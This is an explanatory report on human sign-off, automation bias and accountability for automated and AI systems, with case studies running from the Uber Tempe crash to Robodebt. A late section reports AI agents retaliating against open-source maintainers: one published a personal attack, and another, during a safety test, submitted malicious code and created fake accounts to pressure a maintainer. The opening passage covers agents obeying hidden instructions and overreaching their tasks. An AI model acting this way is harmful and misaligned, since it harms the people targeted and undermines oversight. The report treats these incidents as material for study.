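A real manager would know more about claims than these volunteers knew about their scenarios. But half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were forbidden, while a manager might see a forged invoice once a month, and people who approve almost everything tend to stop checking.

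Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracks where a file's contents came from and blocks forbidden actions without asking anyone. In runs where the agent met hidden instructions, the software cut the number of forbidden actions carried out from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small model, and from 58 to 7 with another. It also stopped each model from finishing four of its 120 legitimate runs. They suggest leaving the clear cases to such software and sending the uncertain ones to people.

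Approval prompts from coding agents are often even less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes anything inside that script.

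Showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't necessarily help them stop an agent from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who approved each action separately let through 40.3 percent of the overreaching actions. Another group first wrote standing rules for matters such as spending money or deleting things. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but let through about 20 percentage points more. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

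Some users may simply have liked what the agent proposed, and users are free to extend a task. The claims manager has less freedom, because her approval doesn't make a payment valid if Alder's policy forbids it.

### Trusting the machine too much

An approver with all the right documents may still defer to the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

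*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 people. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. They also randomly varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect, whether participants who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus.

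People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was still slightly higher, at 68 percent versus 66 percent, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Alder would create a similar imbalance if the manager had to give reasons on its form only when refusing a payment.

The bonus made no consistent difference, which is a reason not to rely on consequences alone. But it was only £0.75, and losing a job is a stronger incentive. Competence seems to have mattered more. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. People who were skeptical of AI also caught more errors than people who liked it.

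Wrong AI suggestions can mislead professionals too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, and inexperienced ones' from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. In a newer trial reported by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six fictitious patients with optional help from ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors still did significantly worse.

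The effect can be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They revised their estimate across an important threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right judgment with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7 percent of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

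The experts may have resisted better because they had already committed to an answer, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Florida's insurance bill would similarly have required the human professional to analyze the claim before checking the AI's output.

### Four hundred approvals a day

If Alder's agent sent the manager 400 requests in an eight-hour day, she would have 72 seconds for each, without a break. The volunteers who used the log or the ledger took about half that time per decision, but they had only 12 decisions to make and still approved between a quarter and a third of the forbidden actions. If a proper review of a claim takes ten minutes, 400 claims would take about 67 hours, which is more than eight managers could do in a day.

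Software companies already have this problem, because AI can write code faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The developers reached the target in about ten months.

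The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests.

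He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written code. Compared with other code by the same author in the same month, it was about as likely to get a human review, received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first review.

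These results weaken the worry that less human review quickly leads to more broken software. They can't rule out slower damage, because the measures miss many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. They also don't show how useful the silent approvals were. A developer might need only a glance to approve a two-line change, but the record would look the same if nobody had read the change.

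Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects from 224 organizations, people reviewed changes with traces of AI use less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users may be saving their attention for the moments that need it.

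Using a second AI to help reviewers may not solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up. One company, StrongDM, tells its agents that humans must not review the code. This avoids leaving a reviewer's name on code that the reviewer had no time to read, though it sounds reckless.

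### The moral crumple zone

Suppose one of the 400 claims was forged and Alder dismisses the manager for approving it. The manager may have become a "moral crumple zone", the term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses in *Moral Crumple Zones* for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built or ran it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Organizations can create moral crumple zones deliberately or by accident.

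One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts concentrated on the operators, and a *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks later read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes, including shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, so they had to infer it from a tank that gave them the wrong impression. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged that night.

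The concept is about misplaced blame, so it doesn't excuse every approver. A manager with eight claims a day, full files and a working refusal button would deserve blame for approving an obvious forgery. An investigator has to find out what she could see, how long she had and what she could change. (Elish's article opens with the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, a case in which the same facts matter.)

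Sometimes the approver lacks authority because of how the software is built. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but leaves the action possible, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the software can do next. The four workflows that went ahead despite a rejection in Deng and colleagues' tests had only advisory reviews.

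A manager can also lack authority even when the software works perfectly. She may be free to refuse any single payment but have no say over the daily quota, the choice of agent or the number of colleagues who share the work. Those decisions largely determine how many forgeries she will miss, and the people who made them don't appear in the log. If the head of claims refuses her request for more staff, that person should have to explain why.

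Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, would require at least one person to have both decisive control over the outcome and an informed understanding of it. This requirement is useful for checking a job description, but it may be too strict for a large company. At Alder, the manager knows the claims, an engineer knows the agent and the head of claims controls the budget. Each can answer for their own part, and the regulator can hold the company accountable for the whole.

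### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Green (2021) makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and found three approaches. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasized that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

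An agency can get around the first approach by adding a person who approves everything. The others assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and most of the research Green reviews suggests that they can't do this reliably. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms, but mostly to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

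There are exceptions, such as a Pennsylvania child welfare office where, according to a study Green cites, staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Most of this evidence predates today's AI agents, which can show an approver their sources and answer questions. But fluent answers could make approvers defer more, and the physicians misled by ChatGPT were using a system that gives such answers.

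Second, Green argues that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing partly because judges could decide how much weight to give them. If judges can't use that freedom to correct the scores, it makes the tool easier to justify while giving defendants very little protection. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can point to the official who made the final decision.

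Removing the judge wouldn't necessarily be better, because a judge who overrides a score badly can at least be asked for reasons and overruled on appeal. Green wants to keep human judgment where it helps, but would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm. Under a similar rule, an insurer would test whether its managers catch forged invoices before telling the regulator that a manager checks every large payment.

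### Duties under the EU AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires a human in the process and also divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The trial with trained physicians suggests that knowing about a bias may not be enough to resist it.

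Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover most of what an approver needs, but neither article sets a minimum time per review or a maximum number of reviews per day. A regulator could perhaps treat 72 seconds per decision as a lack of support.

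These duties fall on companies, and an employee's sign-off doesn't transfer them. If a deployer gave the job to somebody who couldn't refuse, the deployer would be in breach, not the employee. The EU has postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that settles household claims is probably not covered, because the only insurance uses on the list are pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies.

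### Reducing sign-off in stages

An organization can also plan from the start to require fewer approvals as evidence builds up. For example, a clinic might let an AI prescribe acne treatments from a short list. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

Only the first stage is strictly a sign-off, because a later review can't stop a prescription that the patient already has. It can still lead to a correction, and it shows whether the AI is getting worse. The schedule also spares physicians from approving thousands of nearly identical prescriptions, which few people could do attentively. Baum and colleagues note that monitoring is the hardest part of supervising automation to keep doing well, because attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar.

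The early stages cover too few prescriptions to rule out rare errors. If physicians found no mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If they found none in 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. Both figures assume that the physicians would notice every mistake, which the research on automation bias gives reason to doubt. A rare allergic reaction might not appear before the checks loosen.

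After the 500th patient, most prescriptions would have no physician's name on them. If one of those harmed someone, there would be no approver to blame, and the obvious people to question would be those at the clinic who decided that 500 was enough.

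## Who has been held to account when automated systems did harm?

Prosecutors, juries, tribunals and public inquiries have all had to work out who should answer for harm that an automated system caused. For each of the six cases below, the useful questions are what happened, who had to answer to which forum, what consequences followed, and whether testing the software's outputs could have settled the matter. The cases are not a representative sample, because they all attracted a lot of attention and involve very different software.

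### The safety driver and the company

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

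| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software first detected Herzberg |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have seen her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would have stopped the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software calculated that a collision was imminent but did not brake |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away |

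The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and other. With each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to filter out false alarms and let the operator take over. By then a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the impact.

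Prosecutors considered the company first. Yavapai County took over the case from neighboring Maricopa County, where Tempe is, to avoid a conflict of interest, because Maricopa had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The letter gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune.

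Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* gives both sides' arguments at the hearing. The prosecutor said that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was only a matter of time. The authorities said she had been looking at a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program that Uber's employees used.

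The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it spent much of its report on Uber. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The self-driving unit had no safety plan and no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, though he lacked experience in safety management. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because of possible radar interference.

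Vasquez is not a clear example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have prevented the crash. But her inattention was predictable. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at catching a machine's failures when it rarely fails. Software that scored better on tests could therefore have made its supervisor less reliable.

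Uber could have found the software's fault by testing. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British organization, drove a standard Volvo toward a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

The NTSB expected a system under development to make mistakes. It criticized Uber for removing the other protections, not simply for having imperfect software. A failed test would have shown that the car needed a backup, but not whether Uber had provided an adequate one.

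### A jury's percentages

Because Uber settled, no civil jury divided the fault between the company and Vasquez. A jury did divide the fault between company and driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which also involved a driver distracted by a phone.

In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent.

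The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Engineers could test whether Autopilot would have stopped for a parked car if nobody had touched the accelerator, which would help a jury decide what caused the crash. But no test could produce the jury's figure of 33 percent, because the jury also had to consider what Tesla had told its customers and where it let them use the system.

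The percentages didn't determine most of Tesla's bill either, because more than four-fifths of it was punitive damages, which are meant to punish. This differs greatly from the formula in *The Accountability Horizon*, where nobody's share can exceed what they foresaw.

### An airline and its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt paid CA$1,630.36 and applied well within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

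A single member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case from documents. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

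To win, Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care
- the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading
- the airline had been careless in making it
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it
- Moffatt had lost money as a result

A test of the chatbot's outputs is directly relevant to the second point. It is somewhat relevant to the third, because a company that regularly checks its chatbot's answers has a stronger claim that it took care. It would reveal little about the duty of care, which came from the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer.

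The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case with very little technical evidence. It had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but Air Canada didn't say what kind of chatbot it was. Other missing evidence hurt the airline more. Its contract defense failed because it didn't produce the terms it relied on. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

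Air Canada could easily have prevented this harm with an output test, by asking the chatbot about bereavement fares and comparing its answer with the linked page. But the dispute was about whether the airline was responsible for what the chatbot had written, since the parties already agreed on what that was.

In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. This relative candor was a small example of accountability as a virtue, but Moffatt still had no refund. A year later, a forum with the power to order the airline to pay did so.

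### A rule that anyone could check

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. It didn't use machine learning. According to Information Age, it divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the average as what the person had actually earned each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. Their yearly income of $26,000 averages to $1,000 a fortnight. The calculation makes it look as though they hid $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and produces a debt they don't owe.

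Between 2016 and 2019 the scheme recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). One mother who had agreed to a payment plan still lost $11,500 from her bank account overnight and could not afford medical care for her daughter. The newspaper also mentions suicides linked to the scheme.

Several forums dealt with Robodebt over many years. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologized (APRA, 2024). The government later set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. The commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents, but direct evidence of what had happened was so scarce that it had to rely heavily on emails, briefs and other papers.

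The commission's report of July 2023 found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". According to the Goulburn Post, the commission also rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that he had been told averaging was established practice. In a sealed chapter, it referred Morrison and five senior officials to Australia's anti-corruption commission.

That body, the NACC (2026), published its findings on 11 March 2026. It cleared four of the six people, including Morrison, and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of another department while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. Both findings concerned what officials told people who relied on them for accurate information,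 and neither depended on a technical dispute about the software.

The NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors. It said it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove the alleged offenses beyond reasonable doubt, because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

AAP reported that Morrison welcomed the outcome and argued that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. This is reasonable for technical advice that a minister has no cause to doubt. But if relying on advice were always a sufficient defence, "the minister is responsible" would mean little more than that the minister had trusted the department.

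Predictable software evidently doesn't guarantee accountability. Unlike the unpredictable machines that worried Matthias, Robodebt did what anyone with a calculator could have predicted. It still took about eleven years to get from the cabinet proposal to the corruption findings.

A test on a few people with irregular earnings would have exposed the wrong debts. Testing people with steady wages would have been less useful, because averaging gives the right figure for them. The legal problem was broader than individual errors, since the scheme did not calculate income as the Social Security Act required. Someone had to compare the scheme's method with the law to discover that.

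The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, most of them about people and institutions. For example, it said that new policy proposals should include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law, and that departments should have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. It also wanted the law to make clear that the public service commissioner can investigate former agency heads. On software, the commission recommended that agencies make their algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

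### Two agents and two maintainers

In 2026, AI agents targeted maintainers of open-source software, the people (often volunteers) who decide which changes to accept, in two incidents.

The first incident involved an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for building agents. The agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. After the change was rejected, it wrote and published a personal attack on one of the maintainers. Nguyen and colleagues used the incident to try out a diagnostic for unaccountability. They report that nobody could identify the agent's operator for more than a week.

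The agent had a blog and accounts on GitHub and X, and it described itself as a scientific coding specialist. Its operator may not have set out to deceive anyone, since OpenClaw's default template for agents includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. Most of those appeared in discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his account of events.

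During that week, nobody could be brought before a forum. Readers could criticize the agent, but that had no obvious effect on whoever was running it. The other parties were not much easier to pursue, because OpenClaw's license disclaims liability, and the software's developers, the model's provider and the add-on developers had each supplied only part of the system.

A tester could run the same setup a hundred times, reject the agent's proposal each time, and count how often it retaliated. The count would be useful to anyone thinking of deploying the agent. But without the operator's instructions, the tester could not learn from the count who the operator was or whether they had encouraged such behavior.

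The law could make it easier to hold an operator liable, but someone would first have to identify them. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers crimes in which an agent's user is anonymous and the user's intent is unknown. Krook proposes strict liability for users when the risks are common knowledge, which would remove the need to prove intent. The matplotlib attack may not have been a crime, and strict liability would not have identified the operator. A requirement to register agents or verify their operators would address that problem more directly.

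In the second incident, everyone knew who was running the agent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

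Both organizations published accounts in October. The institute replayed the scenario, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. When asked separately, however, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but were more likely to say that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

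The replays, which tested the model's outputs, count against excusing the attack on the grounds that the model thought its target was fictional. However, the model could have treated the statement about a real person as part of the exercise.

The replays could not show who was responsible for leaving the internet connection on, or whether that person had taken enough care. The institute would have to explain that. It completed the first of Bovens's three stages by publishing its account. For the other two, somebody such as a minister or a parliamentary committee would have to question the institute and be able to act on the answers.

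The two maintainers had very different options for complaining, for reasons unrelated to how either agent behaved. The one targeted in the institute's test could complain to a public body with an address and a budget, while the matplotlib maintainer at first could only reply to a blog.

### What the forums relied on

In the four cases that reached a formal forum, the outcomes depended heavily on what people and companies had done before or after the harm. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, Air Canada owned the website, Uber could have kept the second operator, and Withnell could have given the other department accurate information. Much of the evidence came from ordinary records such as phone data, emails and recordings from inside the car. Air Canada lost one defense because it failed to produce the contract that the defense relied on.

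The software's behavior was still part of the evidence. It mattered most in the Tempe investigation and the institute's replays, where investigators needed to know why a system had acted as it did. It mattered less in the Air Canada case, because nobody disputed the chatbot's words. The same was true in an English case Krook describes, in which a chatbot had encouraged a man planning to kill the Queen. The sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the AI was culpable.

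The NTSB, which has plenty of technical expertise, examined Uber's software in detail and still traced the company's contribution to the crash to an inadequate safety culture. Not knowing how to examine software may partly explain why a small-claims tribunal looked at roles and records, but it doesn't explain the NTSB's finding. Technical skill seems to help a forum explain the software's part in a harm without making the organization's part less important.

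More seriously, the forums best able to find out what happened often could not punish anyone. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports from civil suits for damages. The Arizona prosecutors could bring charges, but they dismissed the case against Uber in a letter that gave no detailed reasons. In Australia, the NACC obtained admissions that no criminal court could hear.

Witnesses are probably more candid when their answers can't be used to convict them, and it would be unfair to force people to testify against themselves. But such rules also make accountability harder to recognize from outside, because an organization can face a thorough inquiry with few consequences, or a severe penalty with little explanation. Someone who wants to know whether it is accountable has to look at all of its forums together.

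### Liability law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive may give software tests a larger role in court. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The product's behavior therefore matters more than it did in *Moffatt*, where the claim depended on the airline's carelessness. If a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, tests showing that the same software repeatedly failed to recognize people pushing bicycles could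 be strong evidence of a defect.

The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut that presumption. The tribunal reasoned similarly when Air Canada offered no evidence about its fares. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

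A test can't determine who pays. The court has to identify the manufacturer and may need to find out who controlled the software's updates or whether another company substantially modified it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of some data. It would not have helped Moffatt, whose loss was purely financial, and would not cover damage to the matplotlib maintainer's reputation. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for that product.

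In the United States, a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. As of 4 December 2026, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

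A rule like this could help people in the matplotlib maintainer's position, because the company behind a model is usually easier to find than an anonymous operator. A court would still have to examine what people did. It would have to decide whether an action was unintended, and the agent's retaliation might count as intended if the operator had told it to retaliate. If the malicious code in the institute's test had caused damage, a court would also have had to consider how much the developer should pay for what its model did with the safeguards off.

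## How can an organization be tested for accountability?

Courts and inquiries usually examine an organization after it has harmed someone. Auditors can examine it earlier and look directly at what a test of the model leaves out, such as who approves payments and what happened after the last bad one.

In *Evaluating public accountability*, the political scientists Bovens and ’t Hart (2005) proposed eleven scales from 0 to 5 for rating the relationship between an actor and the forum it answers to. One scale covers the forum's power to investigate, and another covers whether its sanctions are credible. Their example was the Dutch cabinet, which answers to parliament. Parliament was good at getting information out of ministers, but its debates were often routine, and it could not credibly threaten to dismiss them because coalitions had to be held together. Critics called this a "sorry democracy",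 in which ministers could get away with an apology.

An average of the eleven ratings would hide that pattern. The scales also conflict, because severe sanctions deter abuse of power but make officials less willing to discuss their mistakes. Evaluators can weight the scales to get an overall score, but that score depends partly on what they think accountability is for. Even so, the ratings describe the right thing, since Alder and Birch would get very different ratings even though their agents behave identically.

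### Internal audits, named managers and certificates

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues describe an early procedure for auditing an AI system inside the company that builds it. The auditors are employees from outside the product team. Their audit has five stages, only one of which involves running the system: they compare the project's purpose with the company's principles, identify and interview the people involved, collect documents, test the system, and write up the risks with a plan for reducing them.

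Such an audit can find problems before launch, and internal auditors may see things a company would not show an outsider. But they work for the people whose decisions they judge. Management can read a damning report, launch anyway and keep the report private.

British banking rules make individual senior managers responsible for specific parts of a bank. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, a bank's most senior managers have needed a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. The bank must also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, which helps regulators notice anything nobody is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalize the manager in charge of that area, but only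 if they show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run this regime, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He was chief information officer of the bank TSB in 2018, when many customers lost access to their accounts after the bank moved them to a new computer system. The regulator said he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready. An insurer that rents a model also has to check its supplier.

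These rules establish whom to question, which is a large part of the problem, but they don't show whether the manager understands the agent. The threat of a fine also gives managers a reason to document reasonable steps, whether or not the steps do any good.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers an organization's routines for managing AI. To be certified, an organization must assign roles, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and checks samples of the records. It certifies the routines, not the quality of any particular agent. The organization also chooses what the certificate covers, so Alder could have one for its marketing chatbot and none for its claims agent, and many customers wouldn't notice. The certificate also gives customers no right to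 question anyone.

### Why queries are not enough

Outside auditors often have only the access a customer has: they can send the system inputs and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this is too little even for judging the system itself. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the outputs rarely reveal why something failed. An auditor who could also see the model's weights and internal calculations could search for failures much more efficiently. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

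The weights add very little to a test of organizational accountability, because they contain no record of who can refuse a payment. An auditor would learn much more about who is supposed to do what from Alder's approval rules, its contract with the model's provider and its file on past errors.

Interviews help the auditor find out what people actually do. The claims manager may say that her boss expects an empty queue by five o'clock, even though the rules give her as long as she needs. Documents go out of date and people have reasons to make themselves look good, so an auditor shouldn't rely on documents or interviews alone. The auditor should usually investigate where the two differ.

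### New York City's hiring law

An auditor also needs a legal right to see this material, or at least a client who will hand it over. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits but does not guarantee this access. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), this was the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the developer's systems and training data.

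The bias audit mainly tests the tool's outputs. It divides the rate at which the tool selects or favors people of each sex and race by the rate for the most favored group. A ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign in US discrimination cases. The duties to commission the audit, publish it and notify applicants fall on the employer instead, and in principle anyone with a web browser could check whether the employer had fulfilled them.

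In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers as job applicants would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed something. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

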